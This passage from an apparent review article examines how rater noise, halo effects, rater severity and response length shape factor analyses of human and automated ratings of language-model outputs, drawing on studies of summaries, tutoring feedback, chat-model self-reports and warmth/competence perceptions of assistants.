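Weak factors are the most likely to be missed when there are few raters. If the true correlation between each pair of three scales is 0.30, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1.60. With three raters and a single-rater reliability of 0.20, the observed correlations fall to 0.13 and the eigenvalue to 1.26, which may be too low to pass parallel analysis in a small sample.

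In practice the noise is often correlated across scales, because the same person answers all of them. Suppose "caring" and "thorough" have a true correlation of zero, but a halo effect makes the noise in each person's two answers correlate at 0.5. The averages will then correlate too. The table compares this case with two scales that have a true correlation of 0.60 and no halo effect.

| Raters | Reliability | Observed correlation: truly 0.60, no halo | Observed correlation: truly 0, with halo |
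|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

With three raters, the unrelated scales look slightly more closely connected than the related ones.

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed budget should go on more raters or more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each on half as many documents. Neither paper is about finding factors. In the example without a halo, the choice hardly matters, because the correlation is about as easy to detect with 1,000 responses and three raters each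 as with 188 responses and 16 raters each. But adding responses doesn't remove the effect of a halo, and even with a million responses, three raters each would leave the unrelated scales correlated at 0.29.

One remedy for the halo effect is to give different scales to different people, as Koch and colleagues did with photographs. *The role of valence, dominance, and pitch in perceptions of artificial intelligence* recruited 506 people to rate the voices of AI agents. Each person heard all 46 voices but judged them on only one of 17 traits, so every trait had about 30 raters.

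Noise also weakens correlations between two rated scales more than correlations with length, because a computer counts length without error. If "caring" truly correlates at 0.60 with both "thorough" and length, the observed correlations with three raters will be 0.26 with "thorough" and 0.39 with length. A researcher could wrongly conclude that "caring" has more to do with length than with thoroughness. Partialling out length is safer in one respect, because if two scales share only length, their partial correlation stays at zero despite the noise, which shrinks both terms of the numerator by the same proportion.

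### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory extends reliability to several sources of variation at once. When every rater scores every response on one scale, it estimates how much of the variance comes from responses (a in the earlier formula), from raters (b), and from the interaction between them combined with random error (c). If each rater scores each response only once, the interaction cannot be separated from the error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, had the same problem with its highest-order interaction and included that interaction in the residual.

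That study reports two coefficients. The generalizability coefficient excludes differences in how strict or generous raters are on average, and the index of dependability counts them as error. Suppose responses account for 20 per cent of the variance, raters for 30 per cent, and interaction and error together for 50 per cent. With three raters, the generalizability coefficient is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50 / 3) = 0.55 and the index of dependability is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 / 3) = 0.43. For a factor analysis, the generalizability coefficient applies when the same people rate every response, because their strictness or generosity then shifts every response's average equally. The index of dependability applies when each response has its own raters.

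Scores still vary between raters when the raters are language models. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the choice of rating model accounted for 30.0 per cent of the variance in scores, while the person being assessed accounted for 10.5 per cent.

### Three annotators and eight models

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, applied generalizability theory to their own benchmark. Eight language models expressed the emotion of each of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated every output from 1 to 5 for how well the emojis captured the emotion, which made 6,960 ratings with none missing.

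The annotators differed greatly in generosity, with average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. These differences accounted for 29.1 per cent of the variance, and the annotators' different reactions to particular sentences for another 22.9 per cent. The residual was 32.6 per cent. This breakdown leaves out average differences between the eight models, which the researchers treated as fixed effects. Measured as a share of the total sum of squares, differences between models accounted for 0.7 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for differences between annotators.

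A conventional test, which generalises to new sentences but not to new annotators, found a significant difference in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. A test that treated the annotators as a sample from a larger population found no significant differences. Leaving out one annotator changed which model ranked first in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked first with one pair of annotators and last with another.

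In a decision study, researchers use such variance estimates to predict how a larger panel would perform. Sadab and Sakhawat estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.336 for their ranking of the models, and predicted that 27 annotators would raise it to 0.8 and 70 to 0.9. With only three annotators, adding sentences would never bring the coefficient to 0.8, because the error from annotators' disagreement about the models shrinks only as the panel grows.

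Even 27 raters may be too few. The figure of 0.336 is close to the value obtained by treating all the variation in the eight models' average ratings as real differences between the models. Some of that variation must come from the raters. The standard estimate of the real differences subtracts the raters' part, and in these data the result is negative. Researchers usually set a negative estimate to zero, in which case no number of raters would be enough.

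The figure of 27 is also for ranking eight models, whereas a factor analysis needs reliable scores for single responses. The annotators' ratings of single outputs correlated at about 0.17. By the Spearman–Brown formula, three annotators would give a reliability of about 0.38, and a reliability of 0.80 would require about 20 annotators.

Models that produced more emojis received higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with equal numbers of emojis for the same sentence, the new ranking had a correlation of just 0.12 with the old one. But the three annotators differed in how much they favored length. Each extra emoji was associated with a rating 0.33 points higher from one annotator, 0.09 points higher from another and 0.02 points lower from the third, though the decrease was not statistically significant. In a factor analysis of ratings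 averaged across the three annotators, one annotator's preference could have looked like a property of the responses.

The percentages may not apply elsewhere. All three annotators were university-educated and of similar age, and an estimate of variance from three people is very uncertain. If annotators' averages are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for the variance between them runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. The task was also unusual, since a few emojis give a rater little to judge. Raters may well agree more about full responses to a clear question. Still, a panel of three is small for any task in which tastes differ, and having it rate more responses does not make the panel more representative.

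### Strict raters and Rasch models

When responses have different raters, one with strict raters will look worse than an equally good one with lenient raters. Item response models, which come from educational testing, can estimate each rater's strictness, or severity, and adjust for it. A common choice is the many-facet Rasch model:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. The quality of the response is θ, the difficulty of scoring well on the scale is δ, the rater's severity is α, and τₖ is the threshold between the two scores. Suppose θ − δ − τₖ is 1 and the rater is choosing between these two scores. A rater with a severity of 0 gives the higher score 73 per cent of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 gives it 50 per cent of the time. The model can separate a rater's severity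 from the quality of the responses only if raters rate some of the same responses.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) fitted a version of this model to news-summary ratings collected by OpenAI. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four seven-point scales. Agreement between raters was modest, with weighted kappas (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Raters differed in severity and in centrality, which is how much they kept to the middle of the scale. The language model T5 had the highest raw average, but after adjustment for rater effects, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries.

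Rater severity alone probably doesn't explain this change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater would have lowered every source's average by about the same amount. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately, after they were unable to estimate a joint version, so the scores may not share a zero point. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

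Rasch models can also show whether raters use a scale as intended. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness. All nine were less severe than the median human rater, meaning here that they called comments hateful more readily. On a working scale, the thresholds τₖ rise from each score to the next, but the models' thresholds were out of order for the questions on dehumanising language, violence and genocide. This problem was not apparent from the agreement among the models, which on violence was 0.758 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually fix disordered thresholds by merging neighbouring answers. A seven-point warmth scale for model responses could have the same fault.

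Adjusting for severity does not remove every rater effect. A rater may give extra points for length without being strict or lenient overall, and the basic model has no term for that preference. When fitted to all the scales together, the model also represents them with a single underlying quality, θ, so a researcher looking for several dimensions should start by correcting each scale separately.

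### Error and real disagreement

A rater's particular reaction to a response, c in the earlier formula, can be a slip the person wouldn't repeat or a lasting taste. Averaging across raters cancels slips, but it also hides differences in taste. If half of readers find a reassuring response kind and the other half find it patronising, its average rating makes it look neither warm nor cold.

Reliability between raters does not distinguish slips from lasting taste. In the first example, 80 per cent of the variance in single ratings was not shared between raters. The Spearman–Brown formula would give the same numbers whether all of that variance came from slips or half of it came from taste. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people to rate the same responses again. The two sets of ratings would correlate at 0.20 if all the unshared variance came from slips and at 0.60 if half of it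 came from taste.

*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports such a test, in which people's repeated ratings of voices correlated at 0.49 on average. Private taste made up 59 to 75 per cent of the stable variance, depending on the style of singing or speech. A large panel can hide this much disagreement, because its ratings can be reliable even when any two members often disagree. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that 80 raters give a reliability of 0.90 even if the agreement between raters is only 0.10.

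How much raters disagree also depends on what they are asked. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found more shared than private variance for directly visible traits such as masculinity, and more private than shared variance for trustworthiness. If text works the same way, raters will agree more about whether a response is long than about whether it is warm. A small panel would then measure verbosity more reliably than warmth, and a factor based on surface features would be easier to find. Prolific, which runs the HUMAINE leaderboard, reports that when people compare chat models overall, those who pick a winner mostly agree on which response was stronger. In PRISM, the dataset behind *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people score answers to their own prompts, so each score comes from one person and could reflect either a mistake or a personal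 preference.

Preference datasets have often recorded only one person's choice for each pair of responses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied how this affected a reward model that was popular at the time. For 150 pairs, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.802 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.572 when it had several.

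Padmakumar and colleagues then had a language model make ten choices for each training pair. They trained a new reward model to put a wider gap between the two scores when the ten choices agreed. This raised the correlation for prompts with several correct answers to 0.626 and left the other correlation almost unchanged, at 0.799. But the study did not measure actual disagreement, since the ten choices came from a language model and the test relied on three people's guesses about what others would prefer.

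## Factor analyses of rated texts: summaries, tutoring feedback and 25 chat models

The evidence in this section comes from news summaries, feedback on student assignments, and a questionnaire that chat models answered about themselves. The most direct evidence on the dimensions behind ratings of chat responses would come from many people scoring single responses from a general assistant on many scales. These narrower tasks are still relevant to whether raters distinguish between qualities, and to what happens when some of the questions are about wordiness.

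### Three experts and four qualities

SummEval, a 2021 dataset, contains 17 models' summaries of 100 news articles, 1,700 in all. Three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences form an organised whole), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (whether each sentence reads well) and relevance (whether the summary picks out what matters). Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, used methods from educational testing to check whether the four scores measure four different things.

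One of their methods was the multitrait-multimethod table, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. It lists the correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways. For the summaries, the traits are the four qualities and the methods are the three experts. Different experts' scores for the same quality should correlate strongly, while one expert's scores for two different qualities should correlate less, because the qualities are supposed to be distinct. If both correlations are equally strong, either the expert's overall impression is influencing both scores or the two qualities are hard to tell apart.

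The correlations compare how the ratings rank the 17 models. Different experts' ratings of the same quality correlated at 0.69 to 0.81 for coherence, 0.68 to 0.79 for consistency, 0.72 to 0.79 for relevance, and only 0.40 to 0.63 for fluency. A single expert's ratings of different qualities usually correlated less strongly, except for coherence and relevance, which correlated at 0.65 to 0.71. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating the same underlying characteristic when they scored coherence and relevance.

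One expert's coherence scores correlate with another expert's relevance scores at 0.65 on average, almost the same as the 0.67 within one expert, so a halo in each expert's own ratings is not a good explanation for the overlap. These scores are also averages over 100 summaries, so passing impressions of single summaries should mostly cancel out. The overlap must come from something common to the experts' ratings. Perhaps the models that write coherent summaries also choose the right content, or perhaps both questions prompt the same general judgement in everyone.

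Xiao and colleagues then ran a confirmatory factor analysis on the 12 sets of ratings, allowing each set to load only on the factor for its own quality. The four-factor model fitted well, with a root mean square error of approximation of 0.047 (values below 0.05 count as good). The factors correlated with one another as follows.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.51 | | |
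| Fluency | 0.56 | 0.68 | |
| Relevance | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The good fit is weaker evidence for four dimensions than it seems. Each factor is based on three sets of answers to a single question, so it represents what the experts agree on when answering it. A dimension shared by several questions would make the factors correlate, and they correlate strongly. Coherence and relevance correlate at 0.86, so they share 74 per cent of their variance. The six correlations in the table imply a largest eigenvalue of about 2.9 out of 4, with the others all below 0.7. Applied to the four factors, the Kaiser criterion would therefore keep a single dimension of general quality, which accounts for 72 per cent of their variance.

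The loadings were highest for consistency, at 0.97 to 1.00, and lower for relevance, at 0.64 to 0.85. But the fitted model implies that each expert gave 86 to 89 per cent of the summaries full marks for consistency, compared with 9 to 38 per cent for coherence. The near-perfect loadings for consistency therefore depend on the small share of summaries that lost marks, probably ones with errors that all three experts noticed.

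The analysis included no check on length. A longer summary has room for more of the article's main points and for sentences that connect them, so length could have raised the ratings of both relevance and coherence.

### Automated judges that merge the qualities

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which can score thousands of texts cheaply. One such method, G-Eval, gives a language model a description of a quality and steps for assessing it, then asks for a score. Xiao and colleagues made a second multitrait-multimethod table comparing the experts' combined scores with G-Eval scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The averages below summarise it.

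| Average correlation | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different qualities, scored by the same source | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| With the experts, on the same quality | | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Both judges failed Campbell and Fiske's test on average, though GPT-4 only narrowly, because a judge's scores on different qualities agreed more closely with each other than with the experts' scores on the same quality. GPT-4's agreement with the experts was above its average for relevance (0.76) and consistency (0.72), but its own coherence and relevance scores correlated at 0.90. Its coherence scores also agreed more closely with the experts' fluency and relevance scores (0.75 for both) than with their coherence scores (0.65).

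A judge that correlates well with experts on every quality may therefore have measured only one thing. A factor analysis of its scores would then find a strong general factor that came largely from the judge. Xiao and colleagues point to SummaQA, an older metric that tests whether a program can use only the summary to fill in words removed from the article. SummaQA tracked consistency slightly less well than GPT-4 did, but it did not also track the other three qualities, so it is the more specific measure of consistency.

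### Tutoring feedback and the opposite pattern

In a study of tutoring feedback, the automated ratings were less closely connected to each other than the human ones. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a 16-feature rubric for feedback that language models give on computer science assignments. Six features, scored from 0 to 2, concern content, such as specificity, motivational tone and whether the feedback names strengths. Seven are yes-or-no questions about teaching, such as whether the feedback suggests next steps or comments on how the student worked. The last three record whether the feedback contradicts itself, known facts, or the student's submission or the assignment.

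Three researchers coded 200 pieces of feedback from eight models, practising together on 16 before dividing up the rest. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 of the human-coded pieces and used it to rate another 2,000 from ten models. Several features were positively correlated in the human ratings, but most correlations were close to zero in the GPT-4.1 ratings.

The Kaiser criterion suggested four factors for the human ratings and six for the machine ratings. Qian and colleagues extracted five from both so that they could compare the two, and used varimax rotation. The five-factor result is therefore partly a choice, although the eigenvalues levelled off after the fifth factor in both sets.

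Contradictions of the assignment or submission loaded on the same factor as contradictions of known facts, at above 0.89 in the human ratings and above 0.76 in the machine ratings. Motivational tone and naming strengths also shared a factor in both sets. This factor is the closest the study comes to a warmth dimension, but its two features are hard to separate, since praising a student's work is one of the main ways to sound encouraging.

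Human and machine ratings differed most on teaching. In the human ratings, comments on the student's way of working and on self-regulation (how students plan and monitor their learning) correlated with other signs of good teaching. In the machine ratings, neither feature loaded above 0.30 on any factor. Qian and colleagues attribute the contrast to a halo effect among the human coders and to the machine applying each part of the rubric separately.

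There are several other possible explanations. The two sets contained different texts. Half of the machine-rated feedback was about real student work, while all the human-rated feedback was about synthetic submissions. The coders also divided up most of the texts, so differences in how generously they rated could have made the features correlate without any halo effect.

Many of the machine's content scores also had little room to vary. Three of the ten models averaged above 99 out of 100 for content. Each text could earn up to 12 points on the six content features, so an average of 99 means that a text lost about 0.12 points on average, and at least 88 per cent of those models' texts must have received full marks on all six features. When almost every text has the same scores, there is little variation to correlate. Qian and colleagues give this explanation for the low correlation between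 clarity and the other content features, but it could also apply to other features.

The machine's errors would also weaken the correlations if its mistakes on different features were unrelated, just as noise from a small panel of raters does. On human-coded texts held out from training, its agreement with the coders on content was only 0.315 by Cohen's kappa. Comparing the human and machine ratings of those texts would at least remove the difference in material.

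These problems may also explain why the tutoring results seem to conflict with the G-Eval results. The summary study compared 17 models that differed widely in quality, and it averaged each model's scores over 100 articles, which cancels out most random error. The tutoring study correlated scores for single texts, and most of those scores were close to the maximum. A judge could rely on one general impression and still produce nearly uncorrelated scores under those conditions.

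The tutor models also had to keep their feedback under 300 words, so length probably varied less than it does in ordinary chat. Like matching pairs on length, a word limit can create a trade-off, because more praise leaves less room for next steps. Without a limit, longer feedback could contain more of both, and the two might correlate positively.

### Five factors in models' descriptions of themselves

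In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 chat models from 17 developers answer questions about their own behaviour. The factor analysis used 240 statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Each model rated its agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and did so 30 times in separate conversations.

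The factor analysis in this study used the models' own questionnaire answers, not human ratings, and each row was a model rather than a response. It can therefore show how models differ in their descriptions of themselves, but not which dimensions readers use when they judge a response.

Five factors emerged, covering 100 of the 240 statements. To check them, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models scored the responses, each skipping those from its own developer's models. A panel of 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 responses, each covering five statements, one per factor. The table shows how closely the models' average scores from the three sources agreed.

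| Factor | A high score means the model | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts, structures, engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | is original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
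| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Factor loadings from the first 15 runs closely matched those from the last 15, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.957 for every factor. The same 25 models supplied both halves, and their factor scores in the two halves correlated at 0.965 or more, so the high congruence mainly shows that the models answer the same questions consistently across runs.

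Leaving out one developer's models at a time is a harder test. Most factors remained similar, but congruence for Verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. The number of factors was also uncertain. Parallel analysis suggested 19, but Contreras judged many of these to be by-products of the method. He compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five, which explained 31 per cent of the variance in the statements.

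No warmth factor emerged, even though 20 of the statements were about warmth and rapport. Writing many statements about a quality makes a factor for it more likely, but evidently doesn't guarantee one. The broadest factor was Responsiveness, which Contreras describes as a "good assistant" factor. It drew on 11 of the 12 topics the statements covered.

The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their responses (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.18). For example, Llama 4 Maverick was slightly less guarded than the average model according to its self-reports, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

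Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this gap. The ratings' reliability as measures of a model ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, yet they correlated negatively with self-reports. After correction for unreliability, four of the five correlations were between −0.18 and 0.26. Only the correlation for Verbosity rose substantially, from 0.40 to 0.71, but the interval for the uncorrected correlation was wide, from −0.18 to 0.70.

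The human ratings could not show whether readers perceive the same five dimensions. They covered one statement per factor, which is too few to recover five factors, and the 300 responses averaged only about three ratings each.

### What a verbosity factor can reveal

Models that described themselves as more verbose in the questionnaire did not write noticeably longer responses. The correlation between self-reported Verbosity and words per response was only 0.12, compared with 0.87 for Verbosity ratings from the judges and 0.44 for ratings from people.

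Contreras takes the difference between 0.87 and 0.44 as a sign that automated judges rely more on length than people do. Noise in the human Verbosity scores could account for much of that difference, since their reliability was only 0.31. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 gives 0.79. This correction is rough with only 25 models, but it suggests that people's sense of wordiness may follow length nearly as closely as the judges' does.

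Across the 2,500 responses, the judges' scores on the broad Responsiveness scale correlated only weakly with length, formatting and exclamation marks, at no more than 0.16 in either direction. Controlling for these three features in the models' average scores barely changed the correlation between people and judges, which fell from 0.59 to 0.58. So length does not explain why people and judges agreed about which models were responsive on these prompts. This check covers only one scale, however, and length could still matter more for a factor built from ratings such as "caring" and "thorough".

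Adding questions about length to a set of ratings can expose a length factor that researchers would otherwise give a more flattering name. In the earlier worked example, length alone drove ratings of "caring", "thorough" and "thoughtful", with coefficients of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If raters also judged how "long" and how "wordy" each response was, and length drove these ratings with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.8, all five scales would load on one factor. "Long" would have the highest loading, so few researchers would name the factor "consideration for the user".

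If readers react to content instead, and content correlates at 0.9 with length, the five ratings form two factors that also correlate at 0.9. But the observed correlations barely change. "Caring" and "long" correlate at 0.49 instead of 0.54, a difference that would be hard to detect with a few hundred responses. Researchers can therefore learn that a quality overlaps with length by asking readers about length, but not which of the two readers are responding to.

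Other factors can still reflect length even when verbosity has its own factor. If the rotation allows factors to correlate, the correlation between verbosity and each other factor shows how much they overlap. Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, so the overlap appears as scales that load on both.

Researchers often discard such scales. Contreras kept a statement only if it loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and below 0.30 on all the others. This rule makes factors easier to name, but a study of rated responses that used it might drop "thorough" because it depends on both content and length. The remaining factors would then look more independent of length than the full set of ratings was.

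The wording of the questions also matters, because calling a response wordy is usually a complaint. A reader who found a long response useful might call it thorough and score it low on wordiness, while a bored reader would call the same response wordy. A factor made of such questions could measure displeasure as well as length. Studies therefore need to count the length of each response even when they also ask about verbosity.

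### Hidden factors in automated scores

Asking about verbosity or counting words helps only if researchers have already thought of length as a possible problem. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for hidden influences on automated judges without specifying them in advance. Its main purpose is to combine the judges' scores into a better estimate of quality than a simple average, which would keep any preference for long texts that most judges share.

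CARE resembles a factor analysis in which the columns are judges instead of scales. Between 11 and 20 fairly small language models each give a text one overall score. The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, starts from the precision matrix Θ, which is the inverse of the table of covariances between judges. An entry of zero in Θ means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the scores of all the other judges are known. The method then splits the matrix into two parts:

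Θ = S − L

S contains direct links between particular judges, such as two models with similar training. The method assumes that these links are few, so most entries in S are zero. L contains the effect of hidden variables that influence many judges at once. It has low rank, so a few factors can reproduce it. The software fits S and L to the observed matrix, with penalties that favour zeros in S and few factors in L. Each factor gives every judge a weight, and a text's position on the factor is the weighted sum of its scores.

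Zhao and colleagues label the strongest factor quality and treat the rest as confounders, because they expect real quality to produce the most agreement between judges. If the judges' strongest shared reaction were to length, they would mislabel length as quality. When it is doubtful that the strongest factor is quality, they suggest using a small set of human-rated texts to help identify the right one.

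The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the hidden variables are independent and affect the judges in clearly different patterns. The guarantee holds only if departures from the second assumption are small. In real texts, length and content are often correlated, and the method may then fail to separate them.

The clearest link to length came from judges' scores of peer reviews submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. One confounder correlated at about 0.49 with the number of characters in a review, at −0.39 with average sentence length, and at −0.38 with a measure of reading difficulty. It therefore tended to be higher for long reviews written in short, simple sentences.

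Another confounder had correlations of −0.46 with length and 0.28 to 0.29 with sentence length and reading difficulty. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the opposite pattern, but their method can't determine a factor's sign. With the sign reversed, the correlation with length is 0.46 and the other two are negative, much like the first pattern. Length therefore seems to be spread over at least two hidden factors. The researchers ran these comparisons only for the confounders, so the results don't show how strongly the quality factor was related to length.

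Using CARE to combine the judges' scores brought them closer to the human scores for these reviews. The average error was 1.96 points, compared with 2.27 for a simple average of the judges. This suggests that some of what CARE filtered out was error, but the improvement came from the whole procedure, so it can't be credited to removing length alone.

The 0.49 figure may not hold for chat responses. On PKU-Safer, a dataset of preferences about the safety of model responses, another version of CARE found a confounder whose correlation with length was only about 0.12. Zhao and colleagues use such correlations to help interpret the factors and do not claim a unique causal explanation for them.

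## Warmth and competence in adjective surveys and pairwise votes

No warmth factor emerged when chat models described themselves. Warmth appears more often in studies of people's overall impressions of an assistant. Some of these studies start from adjectives and others from votes between pairs of responses. None collected people's ratings of single responses on many scales, so their dimensions describe assistants or the people judging them.

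### Ten factors for voice assistants

The psycholexical method is based on the assumption that people develop words for the differences in character they notice. Researchers therefore collect a language's adjectives for character, have people rate someone on each one, and look for factors in the ratings. In human personality research, this led to the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

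Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, applied the method to voice assistants. They collected adjectives from an online survey of 135 people, interviews with 30 people who had just used three assistants, and 30,000 online reviews. Only 28 words came up in all three sources. The researchers added 339 adjectives from human personality research and removed synonyms, slang and ambiguous words, which left 349. Then 744 people in the United States rated the adjectives on a four-point scale from "untypical" to "typical" for whichever of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant they had used most.

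The analysis gave ten factors, which together explained 49 per cent of the variance.

| Factor | Some of the words that load on it |
|---|---|
| Serviceable | informative, capable, accurate, thorough |
| Approachable | peaceful, gentle, respectful, sincere |
| Social-Entertaining | humorous, playful, chatty, warm |
| Social-Inclined | agreeable, kind, friendly, patient |
| Social-Assisting | pragmatic, diplomatic, benevolent, meticulous |
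| Self-Conscious | assertive, creative, proud, ambitious |
| Artificial | synthetic, robotic, fake, monotonous |
| Confrontational | abusive, deceitful, combative, manipulative |
| Dysfunctional | lazy, moody, inoperable, forgetful |
| Unstable | nervous, rude, grumpy, temperamental |

These factors did not match the Big Five personality traits. Words for agreeableness fell under three factors (Approachable, Social-Inclined and Social-Assisting). Words for conscientiousness, such as "thorough", grouped with technical ones, such as "responsive" and "user-friendly". The Artificial factor had no human counterpart.

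The two-dimensional account fits only partly, because most words for competence load on one factor, Serviceable, but words for warmth are split across three. "Warm" loads on Social-Entertaining, "friendly" and "kind" on Social-Inclined, and "sincere" on Approachable. These three factors correlate at 0.29 to 0.42, so a broader warmth dimension might still underlie them. Völkel and colleagues suggest looking for such a hierarchy.

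Each person rated one assistant once, and there were only three assistants, so the variation in these data, and therefore the factors, must come mostly from differences between raters. The factors show that people who rate an assistant as humorous also tend to rate it as playful, which could come from their experiences with the assistant or from how they answer surveys.

Survey habits probably did play a part. People who rated Confrontational words higher also tended to rate Social-Assisting words (0.27) and Self-Conscious words (0.34) higher. A habit of calling every word "typical" would produce this pattern, and it is hard to see why an abusive assistant would otherwise also seem diplomatic. The survey took 17 minutes on average, or about three seconds per adjective, so some careless answers may have remained even though the researchers excluded people who failed too many attention checks.

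Nobody can partial length out of these factors, because the ratings come from a person's general memory of an assistant, which has no word count. The words related to length also loaded on different factors, "thorough" with "capable" and "chatty" with "humorous".

### Newer models of chatbot character

Kovačević and colleagues later proposed eight personality dimensions for GPT-3, including decency, vibrancy and subservience. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turned these into sliders for adjusting a chatbot's personality. Sixty people used the sliders while chatting with a GPT-4.1 chatbot about stress, a nightmare or leading a team. In all three settings, they tended to want engagement, serviceability and decency.

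The settings show which traits people asked for, but not whether people perceive a chatbot along eight dimensions, because the researchers supplied the sliders. A higher engagement setting could also have lengthened the replies, up to the 500-token limit.

In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) object that models built from adjectives can repeat known traits under new names. They cite the three factors that resemble agreeableness. Their own model began with seven dimensions, some from human personality research and some specific to machines. In three experiments with 395 people, agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate factor. In the third experiment, a standard Big Five questionnaire had poor reliability and produced no interpretable factors.

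Such failures may come from poorly suited questions, but the five factors can also fail to appear when the questions suit language models well. Dregger and colleagues cite work by Zierahn and colleagues that found this with questionnaires rewritten for language models. Sensible questions about each trait therefore don't guarantee that the traits will structure people's answers.

*The Right Kind of Human-Like* (Ischen, Wang and Smit, 2026) comes closest to the warmth and competence account. The study measured how human-like text-based chatbots seemed to 373 participants. It distinguished human-likeness in appearance, capacity and personality, and found competence, warmth and morality within personality. The separation of warmth from morality matches the split between friendliness and morality that Koch and colleagues found for groups of people. But a questionnaire written to measure human-likeness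 can't show that these are the main things people notice about a chatbot.

### Competence before warmth

People usually give warmth more weight than competence when they judge one another. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite for language models in *Human Enthusiasm and Perceived Capabilities of Large Language Models*, based on three studies in China. Their explanation is that another person's competence mainly benefits that person, while a language model's competence benefits its user.

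In the first study, 207 people described language models, usually with three words of their own choosing. The researchers translated the words into English and sorted them with a dictionary of words used to describe people. The odds that a word concerned competence were 2.88 times the odds that it concerned warmth.

Another 219 people then rated language models in general on 49 adjectives. The analysis produced eight eigenvalues above 1, but the first two factors explained 35 and 15 per cent of the variance and the third only 4 per cent, so the researchers kept two. They named these competence and warmth.

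Two factors may be too few, even though the gap after the second is large. The third factor explains 4.22 per cent of the variance, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 2.07. Random ratings from 219 people on 49 words would give a third eigenvalue of about 1.9, so parallel analysis would probably have kept a third factor. The researchers also dropped words that loaded on both factors or on neither, leaving 36. This made the factors look more distinct, as it did in the questionnaire study of 25 models.

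"Patient" loaded on competence, although in ratings of people it usually belongs to warmth. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may see a language model's patience as a product of its programming. If so, the competence factor may not mean the same thing for a chatbot as for a person.

The second study tested whether warmth or competence better predicts people's attitudes towards a model. Among 178 people, competence better predicted wanting to keep using a model (standardised coefficients of 0.45 for competence and 0.19 for warmth), while warmth better predicted liking it (0.41 for warmth and 0.27 for competence). The result for liking is partly due to overlap between the scales, since the liking scale included "kind", "polite" and "approachable", and the warmth scale included "warm" and "friendly".

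In the third study, 207 people rated language models and "most people" on the same scales from 1 to 7. Language models scored higher on competence (5.16 against 4.81) and about the same on warmth (5.11 against 5.06). The priority of competence over warmth therefore does not mean that people see language models as cold. Competence may come first because most people use these systems for tasks, and the order could differ among people who want company.

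### From votes to a map

Votes avoid the problem of choosing adjectives, because voters only say which response is better. In 2024, two researchers looked for dimensions in 22,056 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better response. The votes were on English conversations with 17 chatbots from April and May 2023.

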